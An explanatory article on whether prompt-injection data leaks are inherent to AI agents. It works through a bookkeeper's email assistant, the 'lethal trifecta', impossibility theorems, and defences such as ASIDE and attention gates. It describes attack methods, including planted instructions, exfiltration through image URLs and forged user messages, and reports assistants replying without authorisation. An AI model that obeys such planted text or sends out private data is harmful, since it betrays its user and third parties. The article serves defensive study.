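# Whether data leaks through prompt injection are inherent to AI agents

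## How an AI assistant can be made to leak data

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of text-generating program behind ChatGPT and Claude, together with tools that it calls in a loop to carry out a user's task. The tools might search a mailbox, open a web page, run a program or send a message. Companies sell agents as assistants for email, office documents, browsing and programming. Much of their value comes from access to the user's private correspondence, files, calendar and accounts.

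An outsider can exploit that access by putting instructions in an email, web page or document that tell any agent reading it to send out private data. Security researchers call planting such instructions "indirect prompt injection" and sending private data to someone not entitled to it "data exfiltration". They have demonstrated this attack on products from most of the large AI companies. They disagree about whether the weakness is a flaw in young products that better engineering will fix, or is inherent to the technology.

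### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. An ordinary program around it, often called a harness, carries out actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness combines standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request into a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model replies with either an answer for the user or a request for a tool call, such as opening a file. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces an answer, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

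Bolin uses "context window" for the largest amount of text the model can handle in one call. People also use the term for the text itself, which is the sense that matters for security. The model works from this text, a single sequence containing the user's request and everything the agent has read. In Codex, each new prompt contains the whole previous one, so a document opened at the third step is still there at the thirtieth, unless the harness has condensed a long conversation to save space. Codex also labels each item with a role (system, developer, user or assistant) to indicate how much weight the model should give it, but the labels are in the same sequence as the text they describe.

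In a hypothetical case, Ines, a bookkeeper at a small building firm, asks her AI assistant every morning to summarise her unread mail. The assistant can search the mailbox, open messages and send them. On the first call, the model outputs a request for the unread mail, and the harness fetches eleven messages and adds them to the context window. One of them mentions an invoice from March, so on the second call the model requests that older thread, which the harness also adds. On the third call, the model writes the summary. By then the context window holds one sentence from Ines and perhaps twenty pages written by other people.

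### Indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection was known before most of today's AI agents existed. In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which a passage submitted for translation made GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, abandon the translation and print something else. A day later the programmer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He attributed the problem to developers joining their own instructions and untrusted text into one string. The name alludes to SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor to a website types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that it never treats the text as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language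 models, but in an April 2023 update he called this "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on their current architecture.

In those early examples the attacker typed straight into the application, usually to get an embarrassing reply. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described a more serious attack, which they named indirect prompt injection. The attacker places instructions in outside text that the application is likely to fetch, so that the model follows them as if the user had given them. This requires no contact with the victim's account. The researchers demonstrated the technique on Bing's chat assistant and on test applications of their own. They thought it could also be used against personal assistants that, like Ines's, read email, have access to personal data and can send messages.

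Indirect prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety rules. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) use "prompt injection" to mean causing a model or application to treat an attacker's content as instructions, whatever those instructions are. The instructions may be for an ordinary task, such as forwarding a file, which an assistant should do when the right person requests it. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may therefore not refuse them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also observe that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that has privileges, since the damage an injection does depends on what the agent can access.

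### The four stages of a leak

Suppose one of Ines's eleven unread messages is from a stranger. It looks like a supplier's enquiry, but in part of it the stranger asks the assistant for the firm's payroll file.

The leak starts when the agent reads untrusted content, which is anything an outsider could have written. A mailbox is full of it, because anyone who knows the address can send mail there. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's browser agent, lists attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and arbitrary web pages as further sources. Nothing has gone wrong at this point, because Ines asked for a summary of her unread mail and the agent has to read it to write one.

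On the model's next call, the context window contains a request from Ines and a request from the stranger, both in plain language. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, locates the problem at this point: language models are useful because they follow instructions, but they cannot reliably identify whose instructions they are following. The same model may ignore the stranger's request on one run and follow it on the next, and developers can shift the odds with training and with warnings in the prompt. If the model does follow the request, it produces a tool call to search for the payroll file, in the same format as any search it would make for Ines.

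The harness runs the search with Ines's permissions, so the agent reaches the data without the stranger needing a password. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that an unprivileged party can trick into acting on its behalf. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, applies the term to language models. The context window now contains the payroll file and the stranger's instructions for what to do with it.

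Finally, the data leaves through a way out, which is any channel that can carry data from the assistant to an outsider. The assistant might send an email, or fetch a web address that the model has put the data into, since whoever runs the website sees the whole address. Loading an image works the same way, because the application has to request the image from a web address. Willison also counts links that the user might click, and calls the possibilities "almost limitless". Ines still gets her summary, which may be accurate, and she hasn't clicked on or approved anything. An attack like this, which needs no action from the victim beyond ordinary use of the assistant, is called a zero-click attack.

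Since a leak needs all four stages, its probability is a product:

P(leak) = P(read) × P(obey, once read) × P(reach, once obeyed) × P(leave, once reached)

Writing it out helps distinguish some claims that sound alike. A test that counts how often a model follows planted instructions measures the second factor. A company that stops its application from loading images from unknown sites lowers the fourth factor, but its model still follows planted instructions as often as before.

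A defence that makes one of the factors zero is much better than one that only makes it small, because the attacker can try again. If each malicious email has a 1% chance of causing a leak, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one leak from a hundred emails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. For this reason, Willison has said several times that in application security "99% is a failing grade". The calculation is crude, because attempts against one model are not really independent and a defender may notice them. David C advises developers to log failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works, and the failures may reveal it.

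### The lethal trifecta

In the June 2025 essay, Willison used the name "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can "easily trick" an agent with all three into handing over the data. Willison assumes that a model will sometimes obey a stranger's instructions, so he leaves obedience off the list and asks what else the agent must have for the user's data to leak.

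This kind of theft requires all three conditions. If Ines's assistant opens mail only from a short list of colleagues, it can still see the payroll file and send messages, and it might still write to the wrong Martin by mistake, but a stranger cannot give it instructions. Alternatively, the firm could give its public enquiries address to a separate assistant with no access to Ines's mailbox. A stranger who took over that assistant completely could steal other people's enquiries but not the payroll file. Ines could also keep her current assistant but restrict it to displaying text to her. The planted instructions might then still bring the payroll file into the context window, but the file would get no further than her screen, provided that the program displaying the text does not fetch images from addresses the model has written.

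Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for developers. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the three properties within one session. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for instance with a person approving its actions. Meta's example is also an email assistant, and its remedies are much the same: accept mail only from trusted senders, keep the agent away from sensitive data, or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. An agent may change which two properties it has during a session. For example, it may begin on the open web with no private data and then move to internal systems, as long as it gives up external communication. The rule has to prevent the complete chain, in which an agent reads an attacker's text, gains access to private data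 and sends that data out.

Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it covers any change of state as well as external communication. An agent that cannot send anything may still be able to delete files or make a purchase. Removing one part of Willison's trifecta stops data theft but leaves other harms possible. For example, a planted email could still make Ines's summary false.

The three conditions can also be hard to check. A single email tool can meet all of them, and a trusted colleague can forward text written by a stranger. Users can now connect tools from different makers to one assistant, and Willison points out that vendors cannot protect them from the combinations they create. Human approval is also unreliable, and Meta notes that a compliant design can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. Willison generally recommends blocking the ways an assistant can send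 data out, because he thinks this restricts the assistant least.

### Four meanings of "inherent"

Two specialists can agree on everything above and still disagree about whether such leaks are inherent to AI agents. They may mean different things by "inherent", which can refer to at least four claims.

One claim is that the weakness, which lies at the obeying stage, is built into language models. On this account, they lack instruction-data separation, a reliable boundary between text the model may obey and text it may only use as information, and cannot acquire it while they work as they do now. David C writes that inside a model there is "only ever 'next token'", with no difference in kind between an instruction and a piece of data, and calls the model an "inherently confusable" deputy. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding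 Sequence Models*, offer a proof that, for a broad class of such models, perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible inside the model itself. The claim applies to a chatbot with no tools as much as to Ines's assistant, although the chatbot may have nothing to leak.

"Inherent" can also mean built into agents that combine the three conditions. On this view, the leak depends on how the system's parts are arranged, and arranging them differently can prevent it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several American universities and security firms, argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and enforce security outside it. Ordinary software would then allow or refuse each action the model proposes. Someone can hold this view and still accept that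 models will always be vulnerable to prompt injection. David C, for example, thinks the confusion is permanent and recommends safeguards of this kind.

A stronger claim is that the weakness is built into any agent useful enough to act on what it reads. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it, which may or may not be true. An agent that ignores all such statements will refuse genuine refunds, while one that believes them will pay out on forged requests. Separating instructions from data does not help, because the agent has to rely on the data to do its job. Unlike the claim about language models, this one does not depend on how the model works inside, since a human clerk who could not check the approval would face the same problem.

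The weakest claim is that leaks are merely common in the products built so far. They would then be the result of hasty design and immature training, and could become much rarer without any change in what agents are or do. A loosely related view is that the risk can be managed but not removed. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company aims to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive by finding them first and training against them. A few developers are more optimistic. After tests of Anthropic's coding agent in the summer of 2026, the company's Thariq Shihipar wrote that the post reporting them should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison said he would "love to believe" it but asked for more independent confirmation.

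## The view that the flaw lies in the language model

The case for blaming the model starts with how it takes in text. Software cuts the text in the context window into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up each token in a table that has one embedding, a long list of numbers, for each distinct token. The word "send" therefore enters the model as the same numbers whether Ines writes it in her request or the stranger writes it in the email. The numbers then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes numbers from earlier positions into each position, so the representation of a word comes to reflect the words before it. The model uses the numbers at the last position to compute how likely each token is to come next, and it produces tool calls the same way, token by token.

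This computation follows the same procedure throughout for Ines's request and the stranger's. A model can learn that text after a certain label usually comes from the user, and developers can train it to give that text more weight. But this training only produces a tendency, and an attacker only needs to find text for which the tendency fails.

A database does have two procedures, which is why parameterised queries could fix SQL injection. In a parameterised query, the database determines which records to search and what to compare before it processes the visitor's text, so it can only treat that text as a value. If a visitor types a complete, valid command into the form, the database looks for a customer with that name. David C writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites.

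Processors have a similar safeguard, the no-execute bit, which marks regions of memory from which the processor will not run code. It helps against buffer overflows, in which an attacker's data overwrites part of a program's memory. Pant and colleagues note that it did not end them because attackers learned to redirect code already in memory. In their account, containing buffer overflows took about three decades and several overlapping defences.

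Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database can store or compare a value without interpreting it. An assistant that handled email this way could file a message but not summarise it, because summarising requires the model to interpret the words, including any requests among them. This fix therefore has no obvious counterpart for language models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. The evidence is a long record of broken defences, first in image classifiers and then in language models.

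### Why labels do not enforce the boundary

Developers already mark the boundary with delimiters, such as a pair of tags around outside text, and with role labels like those in Codex. Both make attacks harder, but they work only as far as the model has learned to follow them. A system that enforced the boundary would make it impossible for outside text to trigger a tool call, whatever its wording.

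An outsider can also write text that looks like a delimiter. The company running the model can stop such text from counting as a genuine role marker. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that this lowered attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points in three of four model families, without ending the attacks. Even with genuine labels, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models judge who is speaking largely by how the text sounds, even when the label gives a different source. A model also receives information about each token's position in the sequence, but it can only guess the source from that.

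### The least possible error

Pant and colleagues try to turn this argument into a theorem. They consider an ideal guesser that sees only the model's internal numbers for a piece of text (its representation) and must decide whether the text came from a trusted or untrusted source. If the ideal guesser makes mistakes, so must any part of the model that works from the same numbers.

How often the guesser errs depends on how far the two kinds of text overlap. Let P(z) be the probability that a piece of trusted text has the representation z, and Q(z) the same probability for untrusted text. The total variation distance between them is

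TV = ½ × Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|

where the sum runs over all possible representations. It is also the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of representations. A distance of 0 means that trusted and untrusted text produce the same representations equally often, so the numbers contain no clue to the source. A distance of 1 means that no representation ever comes from both.

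Suppose half of the pieces are trusted, which statisticians call equal priors. The guesser does best by naming, for each representation, whichever source produces it more often, and is wrong whenever the other source produced it. The chance of that is half the overlap between P and Q, and the overlap is 1 − TV, so

least possible error = (1 − TV) / 2

A distance of 0.98 can arise when 98% of trusted text has representations that untrusted text never has, 98% of untrusted text has representations that trusted text never has, and the remaining 2% of each looks identical. The guesser is always right about the distinctive text. It cannot tell the identical 2% apart, so half of its guesses there are wrong and the overall error is 1%. This matches the formula, (1 − 0.98)/2 = 0.01.

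The formula is textbook statistics, but showing that the distance is below 1 in a real model is hard. It is easy for the input embeddings, because instructions and data share a vocabulary. Pant and colleagues compared published system prompts with 50,000 user messages and found that between 62% and 82% of the distinct tokens in the prompts also occurred in the messages, depending on the tokenizer.

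In the later layers, where context has changed the numbers, Pant and colleagues assume that the two kinds of text still overlap. To support this, they measured the maximum mean discrepancy, rather than the total variation distance, on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. It rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 by the last layer they measured, so the two kinds of text moved apart and then partly back together. These measurements are consistent with the assumption but don't establish it, because two groups of representations can lie close together without sharing a single point. In that case the discrepancy is small, but the total variation distance is still 1.

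Attention has to bring content from untrusted positions into the position where the model chooses its next tool call, or the model could not use that content. A developer can train a model on only finitely many texts, but there are endless ways to write the same request, so good behaviour on the training texts does not guarantee good behaviour on the rest. Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing inside the shared computation can guarantee a property they call semantic-faithful control. A model has this property if its decisions about tool calls and refusals depend on the meaning of untrusted text and never on irrelevant details of how someone wrote it.

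### Whether an attacker can use the error

The argument about training shows that a model could pass every test and still fail on some untested text, but not that such a text exists. The final step of the written proof replaces "cannot guarantee" with the stronger claim "fails", which the earlier steps don't support.

Semantic-faithful control is also an odd proxy for security. A model that obeyed every stranger's request, however phrased, would have this property and leak data every time. Pant and colleagues reasonably present it as a minimum requirement for any secure agent, but that means the theorem is about consistency and only indirectly about data theft.

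An error of 1% is an average over ordinary text, so it does not mean that one attack in a hundred works. Much of the overlap may be useless to an attacker. For example, a model's mistake about who wrote the word "the" would not help anyone steal a payroll file. An attacker needs text that the model treats as trusted, that contains a useful request and that the model acts on.

However, an attacker can search for wording that falls in the overlap instead of using ordinary text, so a low average error offers little protection. Pant and colleagues give a version of the bound for an attacker who picks the text that makes the distance as small as a given budget allows. They expect the distance to shrink as the budget grows, but they do not prove it. The bound also describes the best possible guesser, and a real model may do far worse.

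In their own small behavioural test, Pant and colleagues tried five known kinds of injection on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and both refused all five. The replies changed in length and wording, so the planted text had some influence on the computation, but Pant and colleagues acknowledge that no refusal changed. Better evidence comes from earlier research they cite, in which strings of meaningless text led several models to comply with requests they would otherwise have refused. Those were jailbreaks, but they show the kind of inconsistency that the theorem is about. The evidence that models fail comes from the published attacks, and the theorem helps to explain why developers find such failures so hard to rule out.

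### The Defense Trilemma

If a model may obey planted instructions, a developer might clean the text before the model receives it. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on such filters. In the proof, a filter takes any prompt and returns it either unchanged or rewritten. Each prompt has a risk score that measures how badly the model would behave on receiving it, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a chosen threshold.

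They consider three conditions that a developer might want the filter to meet:

- It is continuous, so that a small change in the prompt makes only a small change in the rewritten version.
- It preserves utility, which here means that it returns every safe prompt unchanged.
- It is complete, so that every prompt it returns is safe.

No filter can meet all three if some prompts are safe and others unsafe, the risk score is continuous, and the prompts form a connected space, meaning one that isn't split into separate pieces.

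For example, suppose the prompts are the points on a line from 0 to 1, each prompt's score is its position, and the threshold is 0.5. The filter must leave 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged because they are safe. If it moved 0.5 to a safe point, its output would jump, which is impossible for a continuous filter. It therefore leaves 0.5 unchanged too, even though 0.5 is not below the threshold.

The general proof works the same way. The prompts that a continuous filter leaves unchanged form a closed set, which includes any point its members approach. This set contains the whole safe region. The safe region is open, meaning that the near neighbours of any safe prompt are also safe, so the region does not include its own edge. In a connected space that also contains unsafe prompts, the safe region must have an edge. The filter therefore returns at least one prompt on the edge unchanged, with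 a score exactly at the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues checked the proof by computer.

The mathematics is sound, but it applies to real filters only if they meet its conditions. Bhatt and colleagues show that a working filter is possible if any one of these conditions is dropped. On the line from 0 to 1, a discontinuous filter can send everything from 0.5 upwards to 0. A filter that need not preserve safe prompts can replace every prompt with the same harmless one. If the space consists of two separate prompts, one safe and one unsafe, the filter can replace the unsafe prompt with the safe one.

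Even where the conditions hold, the basic result is only that a prompt exactly on the threshold gets through. A cautious developer can set the threshold so that behaviour there is acceptable, in which case Bhatt and colleagues call the theorem "true but harmless".

They also prove a stronger result, that a whole region of prompts stays above the threshold if the risk score climbs more steeply at the edge than the filter can bring it down. To test this, they scored 82 kinds of prompt on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, and found 66 of them unsafe. They then applied a smooth filter of their own design. The theory predicted that three particular kinds would remain unsafe, and all three did. But this filter moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction that would have lowered their scores fastest, so the test is weak evidence about any defence that a developer would choose. A filter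 that could jump far enough left none of the 82 kinds unsafe.

Continuity is also an odd property to require of text, because no prompt lies halfway between "send the file" and "do not send the file", and adding two words reverses the meaning. A classifier that either passes or blocks a message is discontinuous by design. Bhatt and colleagues respond that a continuous score can be drawn through any finite set of observations. That is true, but the theorem also requires the filter to be continuous, and fitting a continuous score does not make the filter continuous.

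They also prove a version for finite sets of prompts that does not rely on continuity. A filter that leaves safe prompts alone and makes every output safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. A filter could easily meet this condition by replacing the stranger's email with a blank message, since a message that was already blank also comes out blank. But nothing after the filter could then detect that an attack took place, so any logging has to happen earlier.

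Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover training, changes to the model's architecture, fixed blocklists, checks on the model's output or human review. It also excludes systems in which a classifier may reject a prompt outright. If Ines's firm bought a filter that withheld suspicious emails from the assistant, the trilemma would not apply to it. Such a filter might still miss attacks or withhold real enquiries, but only testing could show how often.

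### Building the boundary into the model

Neither theorem rules out that a model with a different architecture could avoid the flaw. Pant and colleagues say each token in such a model would need a mark of origin that outsiders cannot write and that survives through all the layers. They name ASIDE as an early example.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives every token two possible embeddings. A token in an instruction keeps its usual one. If the same token occurs in data, the model rotates the embedding by 90 degrees, splitting it into pairs of numbers and turning each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). "Send" in the stranger's email would then enter the model as different numbers from "send" in Ines's request. The application decides which text counts as data, for example every email, so nothing written in an email can change its status. The rotation adds no parameters and preserves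 the relations among the data tokens, so developers can convert an existing model with a round of further training.

The ASIDE study converted six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using ordinary examples of instructions and answers and no examples of attacks. It also trained the same models with special markers around instructions and data, to test whether a built-in difference between instructions and data works better than labels. One test placed an unrelated instruction either among the instructions, where the model should follow it, or in the data, where it should not. ASIDE raised the score on this test by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, with little change in the usefulness of the answers.

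Indirect prompt injections also succeeded less often. Averaged across models, the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result) fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of attacks and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. The gains were uneven. Mistral 7B's rate fell from 11.1% to 0.5% on the first set, while Llama 2 7B's barely changed on the second. None of these attacks adapted to the defence, and each test was a single exchange without tools.

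Zverev and colleagues also examined the internal representations of one model, Llama 3.1 8B. In the ASIDE version, a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy from the first layer. In the ordinary version, the two also became reliably separable, but only after several layers. When the researchers gave planted instructions the embeddings of ordinary instructions, the ASIDE version followed them almost twice as often, so the rotation helped the model resist them. It still followed some planted instructions with the rotation in place.

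These findings complicate the argument from provenance. Perfect accuracy on a test set does not rule out overlap, since an attacker might find text outside the test set. But a model can contain nearly perfect information about where text came from and still follow the wrong text. In that case, the ideal guesser's error is the smaller part of the problem, and even an unforgeable mark of origin is not enough unless the rest of the model acts on it.

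Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, therefore work on how the model uses the mark. Attention in each layer consists of many parallel units called heads, some of which matter more than others for following instructions. They add a small set of adjustable gates that set how much weight each head gives to trusted and untrusted tokens. After training, most heads gave less weight to untrusted text, while a minority gave it more, so the model could still read an email closely.

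Tests of the gates used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence, here by training a second language model to write the injections. The most successful attacker reached its goal in 97% of attempts against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and in 10% once the model had gates. SecAlign, a defence that relies on training alone, lowered the success rate only to 85%. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the gates lowered the rate from 99% to 1%.

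That is a large improvement from a change inside the model, and it is a serious challenge to the view that the flaw is permanent. But the change does not create a hard boundary, because a gate can reduce the weight on untrusted text almost to zero but never all the way, and a model with every gate shut could not read the email at all. An attacker with full access to the model's internals still succeeded in half of the test cases, using about three times as much computation. Shilov and colleagues write that no finite set of tests can establish security.

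The boundary can also make agents worse at their tasks. When Shilov and colleagues built ASIDE into GPT-OSS-20B, the model could no longer call tools properly. It completed 10% of the tasks in one set of agent tests and almost none in three others. Their own gates mostly preserved performance, but in one set of tests they cut the share of tasks that Llama completed from 34% to 18%. The gates also made GPT-OSS-20B less likely to warn the user. When summarising emails with planted instructions, it flagged the attack 11% of the time without gates and 3% with them. The gates also depend on someone else to decide which text to trust. Shilov and colleagues point out that strict separation is wrong for some tasks, such as installing software from its published instructions, because they require an agent to follow outside text.

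### From models to systems

The view that the flaw lies in the model is strongest as a claim that current models offer no guarantee against prompt injection. No one has shown that a model working from a single stream of text will refuse every planted instruction, and Pant and colleagues give good reasons why training and testing cannot show it. This does not prove that every such model has a flaw an attacker can find, and it leaves open what redesigned models might achieve. Either way, it makes sense for a developer to assume that the model will sometimes follow planted instructions.

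However, an agent is a model plus a harness, and neither theorem covers the harness. Pant and colleagues explicitly exclude systems in which a separate program authorises the tool calls, and Bhatt and colleagues consider only a filter placed in front of the model. Both results concern only one of the four factors in the probability of a leak, the chance that the model obeys, and a harness can still reduce one of the others to zero. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof about whole systems for a restricted class of agents. It shows that if the harness permanently removes every tool that a planted instruction could call as soon as the agent reads untrusted content, the instruction cannot add a leak even when the model obeys it.

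## The view that any useful agent carries the risk

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that even a model with a perfect boundary between instructions and data would be open to attack. In their example, an email requests a refund and claims that it was approved. The agent needs that information, so the boundary lets it through. If the claim is false, the agent pays the wrong person while doing what its user asked.

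*SPA* (2026), a proposal for a more secure agent design, makes a similar point. An agent can carry out exactly the steps its user wanted and still send money to an attacker if the account number it picked up along the way was the attacker's. Such an attack need not contain any instructions, so a filter that looks for them may find nothing.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that separating instructions from data makes sense for simple tasks, but they expect it to address a shrinking share of attacks as agents become more autonomous.

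### Contextual integrity

If an agent can go wrong without obeying a stranger's instruction, another test is needed to tell right actions from wrong ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, not as secrecy. Each setting has norms about who may share what with whom. A doctor, for example, may discuss a patient's illness with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, explains that sending sensitive text is a violation only when it breaches a norm.

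A single email can illustrate the five parameters of a norm. Suppose Ines has asked her assistant to handle routine requests from a building firm's accountants. Ruth, who works for the accountants, emails to say that she needs the payroll file for the annual accounts and that Owen, the building firm's owner, has agreed.

- The sender is whoever made the request, which could be Ruth or someone using her name.
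- The receiver is whoever would get the file, meaning anyone who can read mail at the address the assistant replies to.
- The subject is whoever the information is about. Here that is the firm's employees, who have no part in the conversation.
- The information type is payroll records.
- The transmission principle is the condition under which the information may pass. Accountants may have payroll records to prepare the accounts, provided that the owner agrees.

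As *Privacy Conductor* (2026) summarises the theory, a flow respects contextual integrity only when all five parameters fit the norms of the setting. A roofing supplier would be the wrong receiver for the same file, and sending it to Ruth without Owen's agreement would violate the transmission principle.

Nissenbaum's theory is about information, and in her terms the sender of the payroll file would be Ines's firm. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory to anything an agent does because of what it has read, including payments and deletions, so they treat the source of the request as the sender. This lets them sort attacks by what goes wrong. An attacker can falsify a parameter, such as by forging Ruth's name or inventing Owen's agreement. An attacker can also argue, without falsifying anything, that sending the file would serve the firm's interests. Or an attacker can combine a permitted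 request with a forbidden one, so that the agent treats permission for the first as covering both.

### The two-state proof

The formal part of the argument compares two possible states of the world. In one, Ruth wrote the email and Owen has agreed. In the other, a thief sends the same words from Ruth's mailbox after breaking into it, and Owen knows nothing about it. Sending the file is appropriate only in the first state.

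The proof divides what the agent observes into verified evidence and unverified claims, and assumes that both are the same in the two states. Ines's assistant might verify that the email came from Ruth's account, which is true in both states, while Owen's agreement remains an unverified claim. The observation also includes the agent's memory, earlier messages and the results of every check it made, so the agent has no other information to tell the two states apart.

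Let q be the probability that the agent sends the file after making this observation. Because the observation is the same, q is the same in both states. So

chance of wrongly sending, if the approval is false = q

chance of wrongly refusing, if the approval is true = 1 − q

and the two always add to 1. An agent that sends the file 90% of the time falls for 90% of these attacks and refuses 10% of the genuine requests. Whatever q is, at least one of the errors has a probability of 50% or more. Better training can change q, but it cannot give q two different values for one observation.

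The sum is not the share of emails that the agent gets wrong. If a fraction p of emails like Ruth's are attacks, that share is

overall error = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

If one request in a hundred is an attack, an agent that always sends the file is wrong 1% of the time, and one that always refuses is wrong 99% of the time. Refusing may still be the better policy, because nobody can take back a leaked payroll file, while a refusal delays Ines by a few minutes. At that rate of attack, refusing is better if a leak is more than 99 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal.

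The proof shows that when the two states look identical, an agent cannot both avoid the leak and answer the genuine request. It does not show that leaks are unavoidable, because an agent with q = 0 never leaks the file in this way.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also say that the theorem does not establish that such pairs exist in every deployment, since that depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker controls and which norm applies. They expect the ambiguity to become more common as agents work with less supervision. This prediction about how people will use agents needs its own evidence.

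### Detectors and trained models on paired emails

Their first experiments used 4,200 pairs of realistic business emails. The two emails in each pair differed in only one clause. In one email, the clause claimed that the assistant already had authority to act, for instance under a company policy. In the other, the clause was neutral, and might mention that an automated reply would be welcome. Neither email contained the stock phrases of prompt injection.

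Two of Meta's detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, had AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59 when distinguishing the versions of the emails with the claim from those without it. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen email with the claim than to a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

This is a fair warning to anyone who relies on such detectors alone, but their makers trained them to find the phrases that the test left out. The test also gave them only the email, which isn't enough to tell whether a claim of authority is true. A detector that flagged every claim of authority would have scored well on this test but would block genuine approvals in real use.

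In the second experiment, two assistants that could send mail received the emails. One ran on Llama 3.3 70B and the other on SecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training to resist prompt injection. In half of the trials, the user asked only for a summary or something similar, so the assistants should not have replied. When the email claimed authority in these trials, Llama replied 54.0% of the time and SecAlign 88.2%. When the user had authorised replies, both sent them at least 97% of the time.

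Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian offer only a tentative explanation for SecAlign's surprising result. SecAlign's training may have taught it to resist obvious injections, or may have assumed that no outside action is ever right, which would conflict with an assistant that is sometimes allowed to act.

However, the false claims of authority raised the reply rates by only about three or four percentage points. With the neutral emails, Llama still sent a reply in 49.8% of cases and SecAlign in 85.1%. Both models mostly failed to detect that the user had asked for nothing to be sent. Their standing instructions were also to send mail directly when appropriate, without asking the user first. The experiment shows that training against injection does not teach a model what it has permission to do. It is not an example of the two-state problem, because the user's request contained the answer.

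Another test used about 4,300 injections that people had written for a public contest. Neither model sent anything in response. When asked to flag suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign flagged 54.6%. Shilov and colleagues found a similar drop in warnings when they added gates to a model, so more than one defence has made assistants less likely to warn about attacks.

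### Attacks that forge the context

In an adaptive attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote emails to an assistant running on the same model to try to make it send a reply that the user had not authorised. For each of 150 scenarios, the attacker made three separate runs of up to 15 attempts, and after each attempt another model explained what had worked and what had not. The original emails from the paired set had succeeded in 0.67% of cases. The adaptive attacker succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, and its first email was enough in 61.4%.

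Its most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user. In one case, the assistant read the original email and warned that it had not received the authorisation claimed there. When the same claim appeared in a forged user message, the assistant treated it as the user's own words and sent the reply.

This attacker's helper saw the assistant's private responses, which an outsider would not normally see. But an outsider could develop emails on one assistant and use them to attack another. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tried the best emails, unchanged, on three other models. Of these emails, 92.6% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% on GPT-5.2 and 63.3% on GPT-5.4.

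These results show that models trust forged context far too readily. They show less about whether the problem is inherent, because the assistant's only tool was for sending mail and its instructions discouraged it from asking the user. An assistant with access to Ines's sent mail could search for the message she supposedly wrote and find that it does not exist. It could then tell the two states apart, and the theorem would no longer apply to them.

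In another version of the attack, the attacker had to persuade the assistant without inventing any authorisation. This rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It worked in 79.0% of cases on GPT-5.2, even though the assistant's instructions now told it to check with the user when in doubt. The attacker sometimes invented an authorisation anyway, so Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat this figure as illustrative.

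### Mistakes without an attacker

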